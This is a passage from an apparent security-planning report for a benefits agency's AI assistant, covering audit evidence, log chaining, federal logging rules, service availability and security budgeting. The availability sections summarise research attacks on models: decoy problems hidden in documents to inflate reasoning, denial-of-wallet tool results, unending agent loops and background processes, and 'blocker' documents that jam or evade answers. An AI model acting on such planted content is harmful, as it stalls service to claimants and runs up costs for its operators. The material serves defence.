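*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the server's signature as covering this opening exchange, which ends before the assistant requests a hold. The tag in step 4 does cover the request, but the case system has the same keys and could have made the tag itself. During the session, the case system can safely attribute the request to the assistant because it did not write the request itself. A tribunal cannot rule out that the case system wrote it, so a recording of the session and its keys will not refute a claimant who alleges that the agency invented the request afterwards.

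*PDFS* (2018), a paper on supplying website data to programs that run on a blockchain, makes the same point about TLS in general. The protocol was meant to provide confidentiality, integrity and authentication, so neither side can prove to an outsider what the other sent.

The agencies' advice is easier to defend under the looser of NIST's two definitions, in which the recipient needs proof of the sender's identity. Mutual TLS gives the case system that proof, and the case system can record that identity in its log. But a tribunal would then rely on the log, and the agency would have to show that nobody had altered it.

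Signing each request with a key that only the assistant has fixes the problem, because the case system can check the signature but could not have made it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend signing authorised commands, in a separate list. Each request should contain the time and a unique number, or someone could present one genuine request as two. The case system should also sign a log entry recording the outcome, because a request for a hold does not prove that the hold took effect.

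A benefits agency controls both the assistant's key and the case system's key, so a claimant could say that the agency forged both signatures. A signature from a caseworker's own card and a time stamp from an outside body are stronger evidence, since the agency cannot produce either by itself.

### The evidence record for one payment hold

Suppose an employer writes that a claimant has started work, and the assistant proposes holding her payments for 14 days while a caseworker checks. The entries below are illustrative.

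| Part of the record | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Caseworker 318, logged in with her card | Who started the task? |
| Agent | Benefits assistant, key 7 | Which program acted? |
| Model version | Supplier's exact version and settings | Did a known fault affect it? |
| Context hash | Hash of everything the model read | Is the stored context the original? |
| Retrieved documents | Employer's letter; policy page 12, version 4 | Which evidence and rules did it have? |
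| Tool call | Hold case 20417 for 14 days; accepted 10:42 | What changed, and when? |
| Approval | Supervisor 551, 10:41, signed with her card | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Signature | Case system's signature over everything above | Has anyone altered the record? |

The supervisor's card should sign the case number, the action and its length. If it signs only the word "approved", she can later say she approved something else. She might also claim that the screen showed a different case, so the agency should keep a copy of what the screen displayed.

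A context hash is useful only if the agency also keeps the context, because nobody can turn a hash back into text. The context may include medical evidence, so the agency should store it under the same restrictions as the case file. The general log can hold just the hash, which lets security staff search the log without reading about claimants' health. If the text is short and predictable, someone could guess it and check the guess against the hash. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing and storing that value with the context.

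An agency could meet AU-3, the general control on log content, and still lack most of this record. AU-3 requires each entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. An entry for a successful hold by the assistant's account could include all six items without naming anyone who requested or approved the hold. An optional addition to AU-10 in SP 800-53 keeps a reviewer's credentials with whatever she reviewed or released. FedRAMP does not require it for any of its classes, but an agency that relies on human approval should adopt it.

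The record shows which documents the model was given, but not which ones affected its answer. Asking the assistant to explain its answer does not fill this gap, because the explanation is also generated text and may be wrong. The supervisor should write down her own reasons for approving the hold.

### How chained entries reveal a deletion

A signature on a log entry reveals a change to that entry, but it can't reveal that somebody removed the whole entry. Chaining the entries can. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

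h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Here H is the hash function. Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones in this example.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40, caseworker asks about case 20417 | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | 10:41, assistant holds payments on case 31882 | 7f3a | c912 |
| 3 | 10:43, assistant files its summary | c912 | 05be |

If someone deletes entry 2 to hide the hold, entry 3 will still contain the previous hash c912, but the entry now before it will have the hash 7f3a, so the break will be obvious. If they also change c912 to 7f3a in entry 3, that entry's hash will no longer be 05be, and an auditor who received 05be earlier will notice the difference.

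Without a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere, the chain is much weaker. Someone could delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain with no breaks. An intruder who controls the logging program could delete entry 2, recalculate every later hash and sign the new entries with the program's own key. Keeping the key in a protected chip would stop the intruder from copying it, but not from making the program sign with it.

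The agency can limit how much of the log an intruder can rewrite by sending the latest hash to an outside body every five minutes. An intruder who takes over at 14:03 can then rewrite the entries made since 14:00 but not the older ones. He can still write false entries or omit events from then on, and a hash chain cannot show that an event is missing if the program never recorded it.

A second record, made by a different system, can reveal missing events. If the case system recorded 48 holds in a day and the assistant's log contains 47, someone should look for the missing entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking agents' reports against system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.

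### The files Copilot read without a trace

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief at the security training company Pistachio, noticed gaps in the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Normally, when an employee asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it for her. But if she asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, the log didn't record this. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this worked on any file, including ones she had never opened through Copilot. A departing employee could have used this gap to collect documents for a competitor.

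Korman reported the flaw the same day. Microsoft classed it as "important" and told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not give the flaw a public CVE number, on the grounds that customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told him it did not plan to tell customers about the flaw. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

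heise online's *AI assistant* described Copilot in its headline as having falsified the logs. "Left gaps in" would be more accurate, since nobody has shown that it wrote false entries. Korman argues that any organisation using Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log, because he first saw the gap by accident in ordinary testing. That is plausible, but neither he nor Microsoft has published a count of the missing entries.

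Customers needed to know about the gap in the log, even though Microsoft was right that they did not need to install anything. Suppose a claimant complained that an employee had read her file in June 2025, and an agency that used Copilot found no entry in its log. The agency might have told her that nobody had opened the file, but the log can't rule out access through Copilot before the fix.

Hash chaining would not have helped, because every entry in the log could have been intact. The agency could have found the gap by having the file store record each time it supplied a file to Copilot and comparing those records with the log. It can also test the assistant every night by asking about a known file in several ways, including without a link, and checking that each request appears in the log.

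Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes a similar problem in Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative actions involving the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents. An agency investigating what an agent did during those weeks might be unable to establish who had changed the agent's settings.

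### What federal agencies must log

On 22 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget replaced the government's logging rules with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). The old rules had required agencies to keep more data than most could afford. The new rules apply to systems that agencies run or that others run for them, but not to national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems.

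Logs must let an agency determine which identity performed an operation, the source and destination of network traffic, and which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed. They must also record changes to privileges and equipment, with accurate timestamps. Agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

A year may be too short for a benefits agency, because an appeal can begin late and last for months. The memorandum leaves other record-keeping rules in force. The agency should keep each evidence record until nobody can appeal the decision, even if it discards the rest of that day's logs.

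The deadlines below run from the date CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture, the technical guide that goes with the memorandum. That date was 20 August 2026, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026).

| Deadline | What is due | Share of a system's assets with required logs | Protection of stored logs |
|---|---|---|---|
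| 18 November 2026 | Logging plan | None set | None set |
| 18 December 2026 | Level 1 | 50% | None set |
| 16 February 2027 | Level 2 | 80% | Encryption |
| 6 July 2027 | Level 3 | 90% | Encryption and regular hashing |

Level 3 requires only three months of searchable logs, although the memorandum's minimum is six. Barmettler, whose company sells help with meeting these deadlines, sensibly advises agencies to plan for six months.

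The memorandum mentions that attackers use AI to speed up their work and that agencies can use it to analyse logs, but it does not mention logging an agency's own AI assistants. These assistants fall under the general rules because they are part of an information system, but a log entry that identifies only the assistant would arguably satisfy those rules. An agency could also reach Level 3 with its assistant among the 10% of assets whose logs are missing.

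CISA's guide is more specific. Barmettler reports that under it, agencies should log users' prompts, the system's instructions, the model's outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (its version and origin). Vought requires agencies to follow the guide, so a logging plan that left out the benefits assistant would be hard to defend.

The guide also covers AI tools that help analysts read logs. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that agencies should treat these tools' outputs as derived data, keep the original records, and store enough detail to allow "review, reproduction, and challenge". A claimant needs the same protection when an AI assistant summarises her evidence, although the agency may be unable to reproduce the summary exactly.

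### Signatures that must stay valid for years

A signature is convincing only while people believe that nobody else could have made it. If the supervisor approves a hold in 2026 and the dispute reaches a court in 2031, she may point out that her card has expired or that someone has since stolen its key. She may also argue that the signature method is no longer secure. RSA, a common method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. Anyone who can factor the number in her public key can calculate her secret key and forge an approval dated 2026.

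Advances in factoring and cryptanalysis in late 2026 have made it harder to predict how long a given cryptographic method will remain secure. An agency should no longer assume that a signature made today will still be convincing when the last appeal ends, although not every existing signature is worthless. It should find out which methods and key lengths its cards and logs use, replace the weak ones, and make sure it can switch methods without rebuilding the case system.

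Signatures on records kept for years need a time stamp. An outside service takes the hash of the signed record, adds the date and signs both. If someone breaks the supervisor's key in 2030, the time stamp still shows that her signature existed in 2026, when only she could have made it. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* proposes such a service that also preserves the certificates linking keys to their owners, because without them a court might be able to verify a signature but not tell whose it was.

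The time stamp is also a signature, so the agency has to add a new stamp, using a stronger method, before the old method fails. The new stamp should cover the record itself as well as its old hash, in case the hash function weakens. The agency can do this for thousands of records at once by stamping a single hash calculated from all of them. If it waits until someone has broken the old method, a new stamp will show only that the record existed on the day of stamping, and the supervisor can claim that it was forged shortly before that.

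## Availability of the service

Availability requires the public service, not just the model, to keep working to a stated level and to recover within a stated time. A signed record of who approved a payment hold does not help a claimant whose rent money is late because the system was down.

The benefits agency might state its service level as deciding every urgent claim on the day it arrives. It might state its recovery time as resuming work on urgent claims within four hours of any failure, with or without the assistant. A supplier's promise that its model will respond 99.5% of the time guarantees neither, because the model could respond promptly with useless letters. If caseworkers can do the urgent work themselves, the model could also be down all day without harming anyone.

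### Documents that make a model overthink

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The supplier charges for this reasoning, though users often cannot see it, and harder problems usually take more of it. An attacker can therefore slow the assistant and raise its cost by giving it a hard problem.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid decoy problems in documents that a model reads while answering a user's question. The best decoys were long tasks with many small steps that the model could check. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The planted text also gave the model a reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it, so the user still got a normal answer.

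The team tested nine models on three sets of questions. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1, on questions that took it about 160 tokens without the attack. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every set, so the multiple depended mostly on how easy the original question was. An agency can estimate its exposure better from the tokens added per document, roughly 7,000 for o1, than from the multiple.

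Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. On one set of questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial or open-source injection filters, and none flagged the decoys. Using another model to strip irrelevant text from the documents removed the extra reasoning when the decoy was woven into the subject matter, but it roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. A simpler protection is to limit how much reasoning the model may do. The software should set that limit based on the caseworker's request, because a planted passage could cause the model to set a higher one.

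An attacker who can prompt the model directly can strain the service without planting content for the model to read. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes crafted prompts that drew an average of about 19,000 reasoning tokens across ten models, compared with 1,222 for simple factual questions. This matters most for a public chatbot on the agency's website, where anyone can send such prompts at any hour.

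### Agents that do not stop

An agent works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it decides it has finished. If a tool keeps returning an error or an incomplete answer, the agent may keep trying.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches agents' source code for loops with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. In one project, the software called the model again whenever the model requested a web search, and only the model could end the loop. Each round made the context longer.

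That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. The program finds only loops visible in the code, and it ignores an agent that keeps working without making progress. Most popular frameworks for building agents include a step limit, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out, set it too high or put it around the wrong part of their code.

The limits also count different things. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists a limit of 40 rounds in one framework, 40 turns in another and 25 "supersteps" in a third. An officer should ask the supplier how many tool calls the limit allows, and whether it also covers any other agents or programs that the assistant starts. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with email and file access responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition, and a step limit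 on the original task would not stop those processes.

Software can also detect some loops before they reach the limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that hashes the name and inputs of each tool call and compares the hash with those of the last 20 calls. If an agent keeps making the same call, the detector catches it within three repetitions. It would miss an agent that asks for page 1, then page 2, then page 3 of a document that never ends, because the inputs change with each call.

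### Running up the bill

Suppliers usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. When an agent calls a tool, the result normally stays in the context, so the agency pays for the model to read it again at every later step. If the context starts with P tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over N calls is

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 860,000, so four times as many calls use about 13 times as many input tokens.

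An attacker who controls one of the tools can exploit this by returning long results and a reason to call the tool again. Security researchers call an attack on the victim's budget "denial of wallet". In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested six such attacks in 243 runs on models from six families. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 for one session, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. They also report a 14,293-fold increase, which compares a session's total input with that of its first call. Normal sessions also grow after the first call, so the dollar figures are a better measure of the damage.

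The tasks may still succeed, which makes the attack hard to notice. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool that eventually returned the correct result but raised the cost of a query up to 658 times. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the server memory used to keep track of contexts. An agency that runs its own model would receive no bill, but a few such queries at once could leave its caseworkers waiting.

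Suppose the benefits assistant handles 100,000 requests a month at 2 cents each, for a monthly bill of $2,000. If almost all of that cost came from output, an attacker who made every answer 50 times as long would raise the bill to about $100,000. If half the cost came from input, the bill would be $51,000. If output accounted for almost all the cost but planted documents reached only 1% of requests, the bill would be about $2,980, an increase that a finance officer might attribute to a busy month.

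An overall spending limit prevents a large bill but can cause an outage. If the limit is $4,000 a month and each of an attacker's requests costs $1, the attacker could use up the budget with 4,000 requests, and the assistant would then stop working for everyone. The agency should therefore limit spending per task and per user first, and keep the overall limit as a last resort.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested four limits together, on context size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, but the replayed attacks could not adapt to the limits. In a separate live test, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps, so limits this tight might interrupt a complicated benefits claim.

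Shortening old tool results also helps, and it does less harm than deleting them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 or 11 when those results were shortened, depending on the supplier, but only two when they were deleted. An agency should not assume that the tools it installs include these protections. Of the 95 public tool projects that the team read in full, only 17 had any such safeguard, and one limited cost.

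### Documents that stop the assistant from answering

A planted document can also make the assistant useless without slowing it down. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. The attacker adds one "blocker" document, which works in two parts:

1. The document opens with the question that the attacker wants to block, the same trick as in the poisoning attack described earlier. The retrieval software selected it more than 97% of the time.
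2. The rest pushes the model towards refusing, for example because the information seems insufficient or unsafe. The team found suitable text by changing one token at a time and keeping whichever version brought the system's reply closest to a refusal.

The genuine documents are still in the context, but the model does not use them. A claimant could try to hide an old overpayment by uploading a document that matches the question caseworkers usually ask about overpayments.

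The blockers kept six small open models from answering between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model and the setup. In a much smaller test, they kept larger models from answering one to three of the ten questions each was asked. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave. The study also found that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, because developers had trained them to refuse when in doubt. This finding may apply better to current models than the rates do.

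When a model plainly refuses to answer, users can at least tell that something is wrong. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) produced documents that make a model reply fluently without answering, usually by inventing a disagreement between sources. For example, a caseworker who asks how long a tenant has to report a new rent might be told that "guidance varies" and that she should consult a specialist, and she would probably blame the policy manual for the unclear answer.

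This attack worked on about 80% or more of questions in the main tests on three small open models. Filters that look for unnatural text did little better than guessing on one set of questions, and on another the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones. The attacker must be able to add a document to the index, so the controls against other planted documents also help against jamming. An ordinary uptime monitor can't detect jamming because the assistant still replies every time, but the nightly policy questions described earlier can if the agency counts an evasive answer as a failure.

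### Four services in a row

Most interruptions will have ordinary causes, such as an expired certificate or a failed update. The assistant depends on several services, and it stops working if any one of them fails.

Suppose an AI service needs the staff login service, the retrieval index, the hosted model and the case system, and each works 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work at once about 98.0% of the time (0.995^4). In a 30-day month of 720 hours, that means roughly 14 hours of downtime, compared with 3.6 hours if it needed only one of them.

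Adding a second model supplier reduces downtime only from about 14.3 hours to 10.8, assuming either supplier can do the work. Both suppliers will be down together only 0.0025% of the time, but the other three services still fail as often as before. If caseworkers can do without the assistant, they need only the login service and the case system, and downtime falls to about 7.2 hours.

These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. If two of the services run in the same data centre, they may fail together, which reduces the total downtime but makes a supposedly separate backup much less useful. A monthly average also doesn't show when outages happen. An outage of three and a half hours may affect nobody on a Sunday night but could leave thousands of people without money on the morning before payday.

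### When the government withdraws a model

An uptime calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a supplier will be barred from providing a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order that suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it therefore had to disable both models for all its customers.

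The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. "All customers" would include public bodies, although Xinhua does not name any that lost service. A service with 99.5% uptime would take more than ten years to accumulate 19 days of downtime. The order named only two models, so an agency that had already tested another Claude model could have switched without signing a new contract.

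The Pentagon's action against Anthropic has lasted longer but affects fewer users. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

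Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. These restrictions do not apply to a state benefits agency, but they could affect one indirectly if a contractor that serves both the agency and the Pentagon stops using Claude altogether. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled that a separate designation, made under a different law, was unlawful.

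On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. An agency planning its purchases should not rely on that prediction.

The two cases had different legal grounds, and neither followed a technical failure, so extra servers at the same supplier would not have helped. An agency should therefore record which model is inside each product it buys, since products from different companies may depend on the same model.

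### What each fallback covers

| Measure | Attack that exhausts the assistant | Supplier outage | Legal withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, spending and step limits | Helps | No help | No help |
| Second supplier | Helps little | Helps | Helps, unless the order covers both |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Stops the bill but not the queue | Helps | Helps, unless the order bans its use |
| Staffed manual procedure | Helps | Helps | Helps |

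Limits cost little to set up, but they sometimes stop honest users. If the public chatbot allows 20 questions an hour from each internet address, people who share a connection in a library or a homeless shelter may block one another. A step limit can also leave a task half finished, with the hold in place and the letter to the claimant unsent. The agency can use its own records to set the step limit somewhat above what nearly all genuine tasks need, and send any task that reaches the limit to a caseworker with a list of the steps already taken.

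The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person, and that systems keep some functions working when others fail. The safest way to fail depends on who bears the loss. If the assistant fails while a payment is on hold, the agency may think it safest to leave the hold in place until the assistant is working again, but a claimant with no savings is safer if the hold expires on a fixed date unless a caseworker renews it.

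A second supplier requires another contract and security review. It also requires separate tests, because a different model can produce different drafts from the same instructions. The agency should send the second supplier a small share of real work, perhaps 5%, so that staff know the service works. Having a second supplier helps little against decoy problems, since Kumar and colleagues found that a decoy tuned for one model often works on others. If a popular model suddenly becomes unavailable, many of its customers will turn to the same few alternatives, so the contract with the second supplier should reserve capacity.

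The agency can keep its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and no supplier can switch that copy off. But the agency must pay for hardware that may sit idle, and the downloadable models in the tests described earlier were easier to hijack. The copy makes more sense as a reduced service that summarises letters and has no tools than as a full replacement.

A manual procedure covers every column of the table, but only for as much work as the staff can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 claims arrive each working day, 120 of them urgent, and that 25 caseworkers work seven hours each, for a total of 175 hours. They can decide 700 claims a day with the assistant, at 15 minutes each, but only 262 without it, at 40 minutes each.

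They can still decide all the urgent claims on the day they arrive, which meets the stated level. But the backlog grows by 338 claims a day and would reach nearly 4,400 after 13 working days, about as long as the June withdrawal lasted. Once the assistant returned, the office could clear only 100 extra claims a day, so catching up would take almost nine weeks. If the agency had cut its staff to 22 because the assistant saved time, the backlog would reach about 4,800. Those 22 people could decide only 616 claims a day once the assistant returned, so clearing the backlog without overtime would take about 300 working days, more than a year.

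The benefits agency should start with limits and a manual procedure, because the limits are cheap and the procedure works whatever causes the outage. A second supplier is worth considering if the backlog from a long outage would do serious harm. Self-hosting is hard to justify for availability alone, unless another part of government already runs the hardware.

### Practising without the assistant

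The manual procedure depends on the 40 minutes a claim takes by hand, a figure that goes out of date. Caseworkers who use the assistant every day stop looking up the rules themselves and forget the ones they seldom need. New staff may never have decided a claim without it. Paper forms and letter templates fall behind changes in the law, and managers have no reason to notice because nobody uses them.

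A drill can show how far this has gone. Once a quarter, a manager switches off the assistant for one team without warning and gives the team 40 closed claims whose correct outcomes the agency already knows, so mistakes don't affect any claimants. The manager records how long each claim takes, how many decisions are wrong and what the team could not find or open.

If claims take 60 minutes instead of 40, the office can decide 175 a day and still handle the 120 urgent ones. If they take more than about 87 minutes, the office can't decide all the urgent claims, and the agency no longer meets its own requirement. Four mistakes in 40 claims could reflect a true error rate anywhere between about 3% and 24%, so the manager should combine the results of several drills before drawing conclusions about accuracy.

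The manager should also find out why the team was slow. If a second drill a week later goes much faster, the staff were out of practice, and regular sessions will help. If it is just as slow, the cause is more likely a missing template, an expired login or a rule now recorded only in the assistant's instructions. Comparing new staff with experienced colleagues shows who needs training. If the team knows the date in advance, it will prepare, and the drill will reveal little about how it would handle an unexpected outage.

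## Deciding how much protection is worth its cost

A quarterly drill takes caseworkers away from live claims, and a second model supplier costs money even if the first never fails. No agency has the money and staff for every protection, so the security officer has to decide which ones to adopt and when to stop adding more.

### What the law asks for

US law requires proportionate protection, which may be much less than an agency could buy. Section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, makes the head of each agency responsible for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a security failure would cause. It also requires agencies to "cost-effectively reduce risks to an acceptable level", but gives no formula and does not define "acceptable".

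*Circular No. A-130*, the government's general policy on managing information, calls this standard "adequate security". Its 2016 definition, reproduced in NIST's glossary entry *adequate security*, refers to "cost-effective security controls". The entry also includes a definition for systems engineers, under which a system is secure enough when any further improvement in security would do disproportionate damage to its other objectives, such as performance. This test is helpful for AI because a control can be cheap to buy and still make an assistant much less useful.

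Section 3554 requires agencies to comply with federal standards and directives, separately from the cost test. An officer can therefore use cost to choose between ways of meeting a rule, or to decide how far to go beyond it, but she cannot omit a mandatory control because she thinks it is poor value.

### Expected loss

Expected annual loss is the yearly probability of a breach multiplied by the loss it would cause. All the benefits agency's figures below are illustrative. Suppose the agency estimates a 20% chance each year of a serious breach through the assistant, which would cost it $10 million in repairs, legal claims and lost work. The expected loss is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. This is an average, since the agency would lose $10 million in about one year in five and nothing in the others.

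*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) points out that the loss can come from a failure of any of the five objectives. The loss should also include what residents lose. If the breach would cost 5,000 households an average of $6,000 each through missed rent and debt, that adds $30 million, bringing the total loss to $40 million and the expected loss to $8 million a year.

Published averages are a poor substitute for this exercise. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) quotes an average cost of $4.88 million per data breach in 2024, but that figure measures the cost to the breached organisations. The officer could learn very little from it about 5,000 missed rent payments.

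### The best budget

An agency that spent its entire expected loss from breaches on security would be worse off than if it had spent nothing, because some risk would remain. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) derives the optimal amount to spend, using a model in which each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it.

Let v be the yearly probability of a breach without extra spending, L the loss and z the extra amount spent each year. One of the curves they use gives a remaining probability of

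v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how effective the spending is. With α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the probability, and $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. The best budget follows in four steps:

1. After spending z, the expected loss is vL / (αz + 1).
2. The total yearly cost is that loss plus the spending: vL / (αz + 1) + z.
3. The total is lowest when one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1.
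4. Solving for z gives z* = (√(vαL) − 1) / α.

With v = 0.2, L = $10 million and α = 0.00001, vαL is 20. Its square root is about 4.47, so the best budget is about $347,000. Spending that much lowers the probability of a breach from 20% to about 4.5% and the expected loss from $2 million to about $447,000.

If the agency also counts residents' losses, L is $40 million, vαL is 80 and the best budget rises to about $794,000. The loss has quadrupled, but the budget has only slightly more than doubled because each additional dollar reduces the risk by less. An officer who left out residents' losses would spend $347,000, and the agency and residents together would be about $450,000 a year worse off than with the larger budget.

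If vαL is 1 or less, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar saves less than a dollar. At this value of α, that applies to any system with an expected loss of $100,000 a year or less.

### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb also proved that for two families of curves, one of which includes this curve, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For this curve, the maximum is 25%, reached when vαL is 4. The two budgets above are about 17% and 10% of the expected loss.

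The proof assumes a single threat, a single period and a decision-maker who cares only about averages. It also assumes that the agency already has some security in place and pays no fixed cost to add more, but AI controls often have a fixed cost. Suppose the agency must spend $500,000 on a gateway in front of its old case system before further spending reduces risk. The best total spending is then about $847,000, or 42% of the $2 million expected loss. The spending is still worthwhile because it lowers the agency's total cost from $2 million to about $1.3 million.

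Other curves break the rule without any fixed cost. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed one that meets all the original conditions and has a best budget close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, the figure approached 100%. For example, if every dollar removed the same amount of risk until none was left, and removing all of it cost $1.9 million, an agency with an expected loss of $2 million should spend the full $1.9 million, or 95%.

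Hausken had published counterexamples earlier, using curves further from the original conditions. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, extended the 37% result to many more curves. It also acknowledges that the result can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold. An officer should therefore ask for an explanation when a proposal costs more than 37% of the expected loss, but should not reject it for that reason alone.

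Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves is more useful for AI because it shows that protecting something very easy to attack can cost so much that the money is better spent elsewhere. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10% and 70%. The value of the spending depends on how much it lowers the expected loss. Prompt injection may be one of the attacks that cost too much to prevent, which is another reason to spend on limiting the assistant's powers before buying filters.

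### Putting a range on the answer

The formula looks more precise than its inputs. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is "no simple procedure" for finding the probabilities, and an agency with a new AI assistant has almost no history from which to estimate them. The officer should therefore calculate the best budget for several plausible values of those probabilities.

| Yearly probability of a breach | Best budget if the loss is $10 million | Best budget if the loss is $40 million |
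|---|---|---|
| 5% | $124,000 | $347,000 |
| 20% | $347,000 | $794,000 |
| 50% | $607,000 | $1,314,000 |

The largest figure is more than ten times the smallest. The effectiveness of the spending, α, is also uncertain. At a 20% probability and a $10 million loss, the best budget rises from $347,000 to $500,000 if α is a fifth of the assumed value, but falls to zero if α is a twentieth of it, because the controls are then too weak to justify their cost.

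The officer still has to choose a budget, and comparing the cost of each possible mistake can help. A budget of $350,000 would cost about $114,000 a year more than necessary if the mildest case in the table is true, but about $2.1 million more if the worst case is. A budget of $720,000 would cost about $430,000 more than necessary in either case. If she has no idea which case is closer to the truth, $720,000 is the safer choice.

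### Losses that the formula handles badly

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2 billion has the same expected loss as a 20% chance of losing $10 million, so the formula recommends spending $347,000 on both. Most people would want to spend more on preventing the $2 billion loss. Gordon and Loeb say their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. That warning plainly applies to government, so a benefits agency can use the model for ordinary breaches but should plan separately for one that could stop payments to everybody.

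The model also assumes that the agency's spending has no effect on the threat. Real attackers look for the easiest route, so protecting the upload page may just make them switch to email. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. Depending on costs, the defender's best option is to leave sufficient defences as they are, buy enough protection to deter the attack, or accept that some attacks will succeed and find and repair the problems faster. Faster repair can be worth paying for even if it prevents no attacks. For the benefits agency, correcting wrongful payment holds after two days instead of 14 would spare claimants much of the harm.

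Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after someone publishes a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds these bursts to the model, along with defences that lose value as they age. In one simulation, attacks would arrive at a rate of 27 per period if none triggered others. Each attack directly sets off an average of 0.6 more, which raises the long-run rate to 67.5. Budgets that responded to attacks did better than fixed ones in the paper's numerical tests. An agency could apply this finding by reserving part of its budget for extra checks in the weeks after an attack.

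Some harms have no sensible price. If a leak would reveal the address of a claimant hiding from a violent partner, the officer should not invent a dollar value for it, but leaving it out would value it at zero. She can instead work out how much it costs to prevent one such leak. If a $120,000 control lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1%, the agency pays about $13 million for each leak it prevents. Senior officials can then decide openly whether that is worth it. They should also consider the much cheaper option of leaving those addresses out of the index.

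### Costs that are not on the invoice

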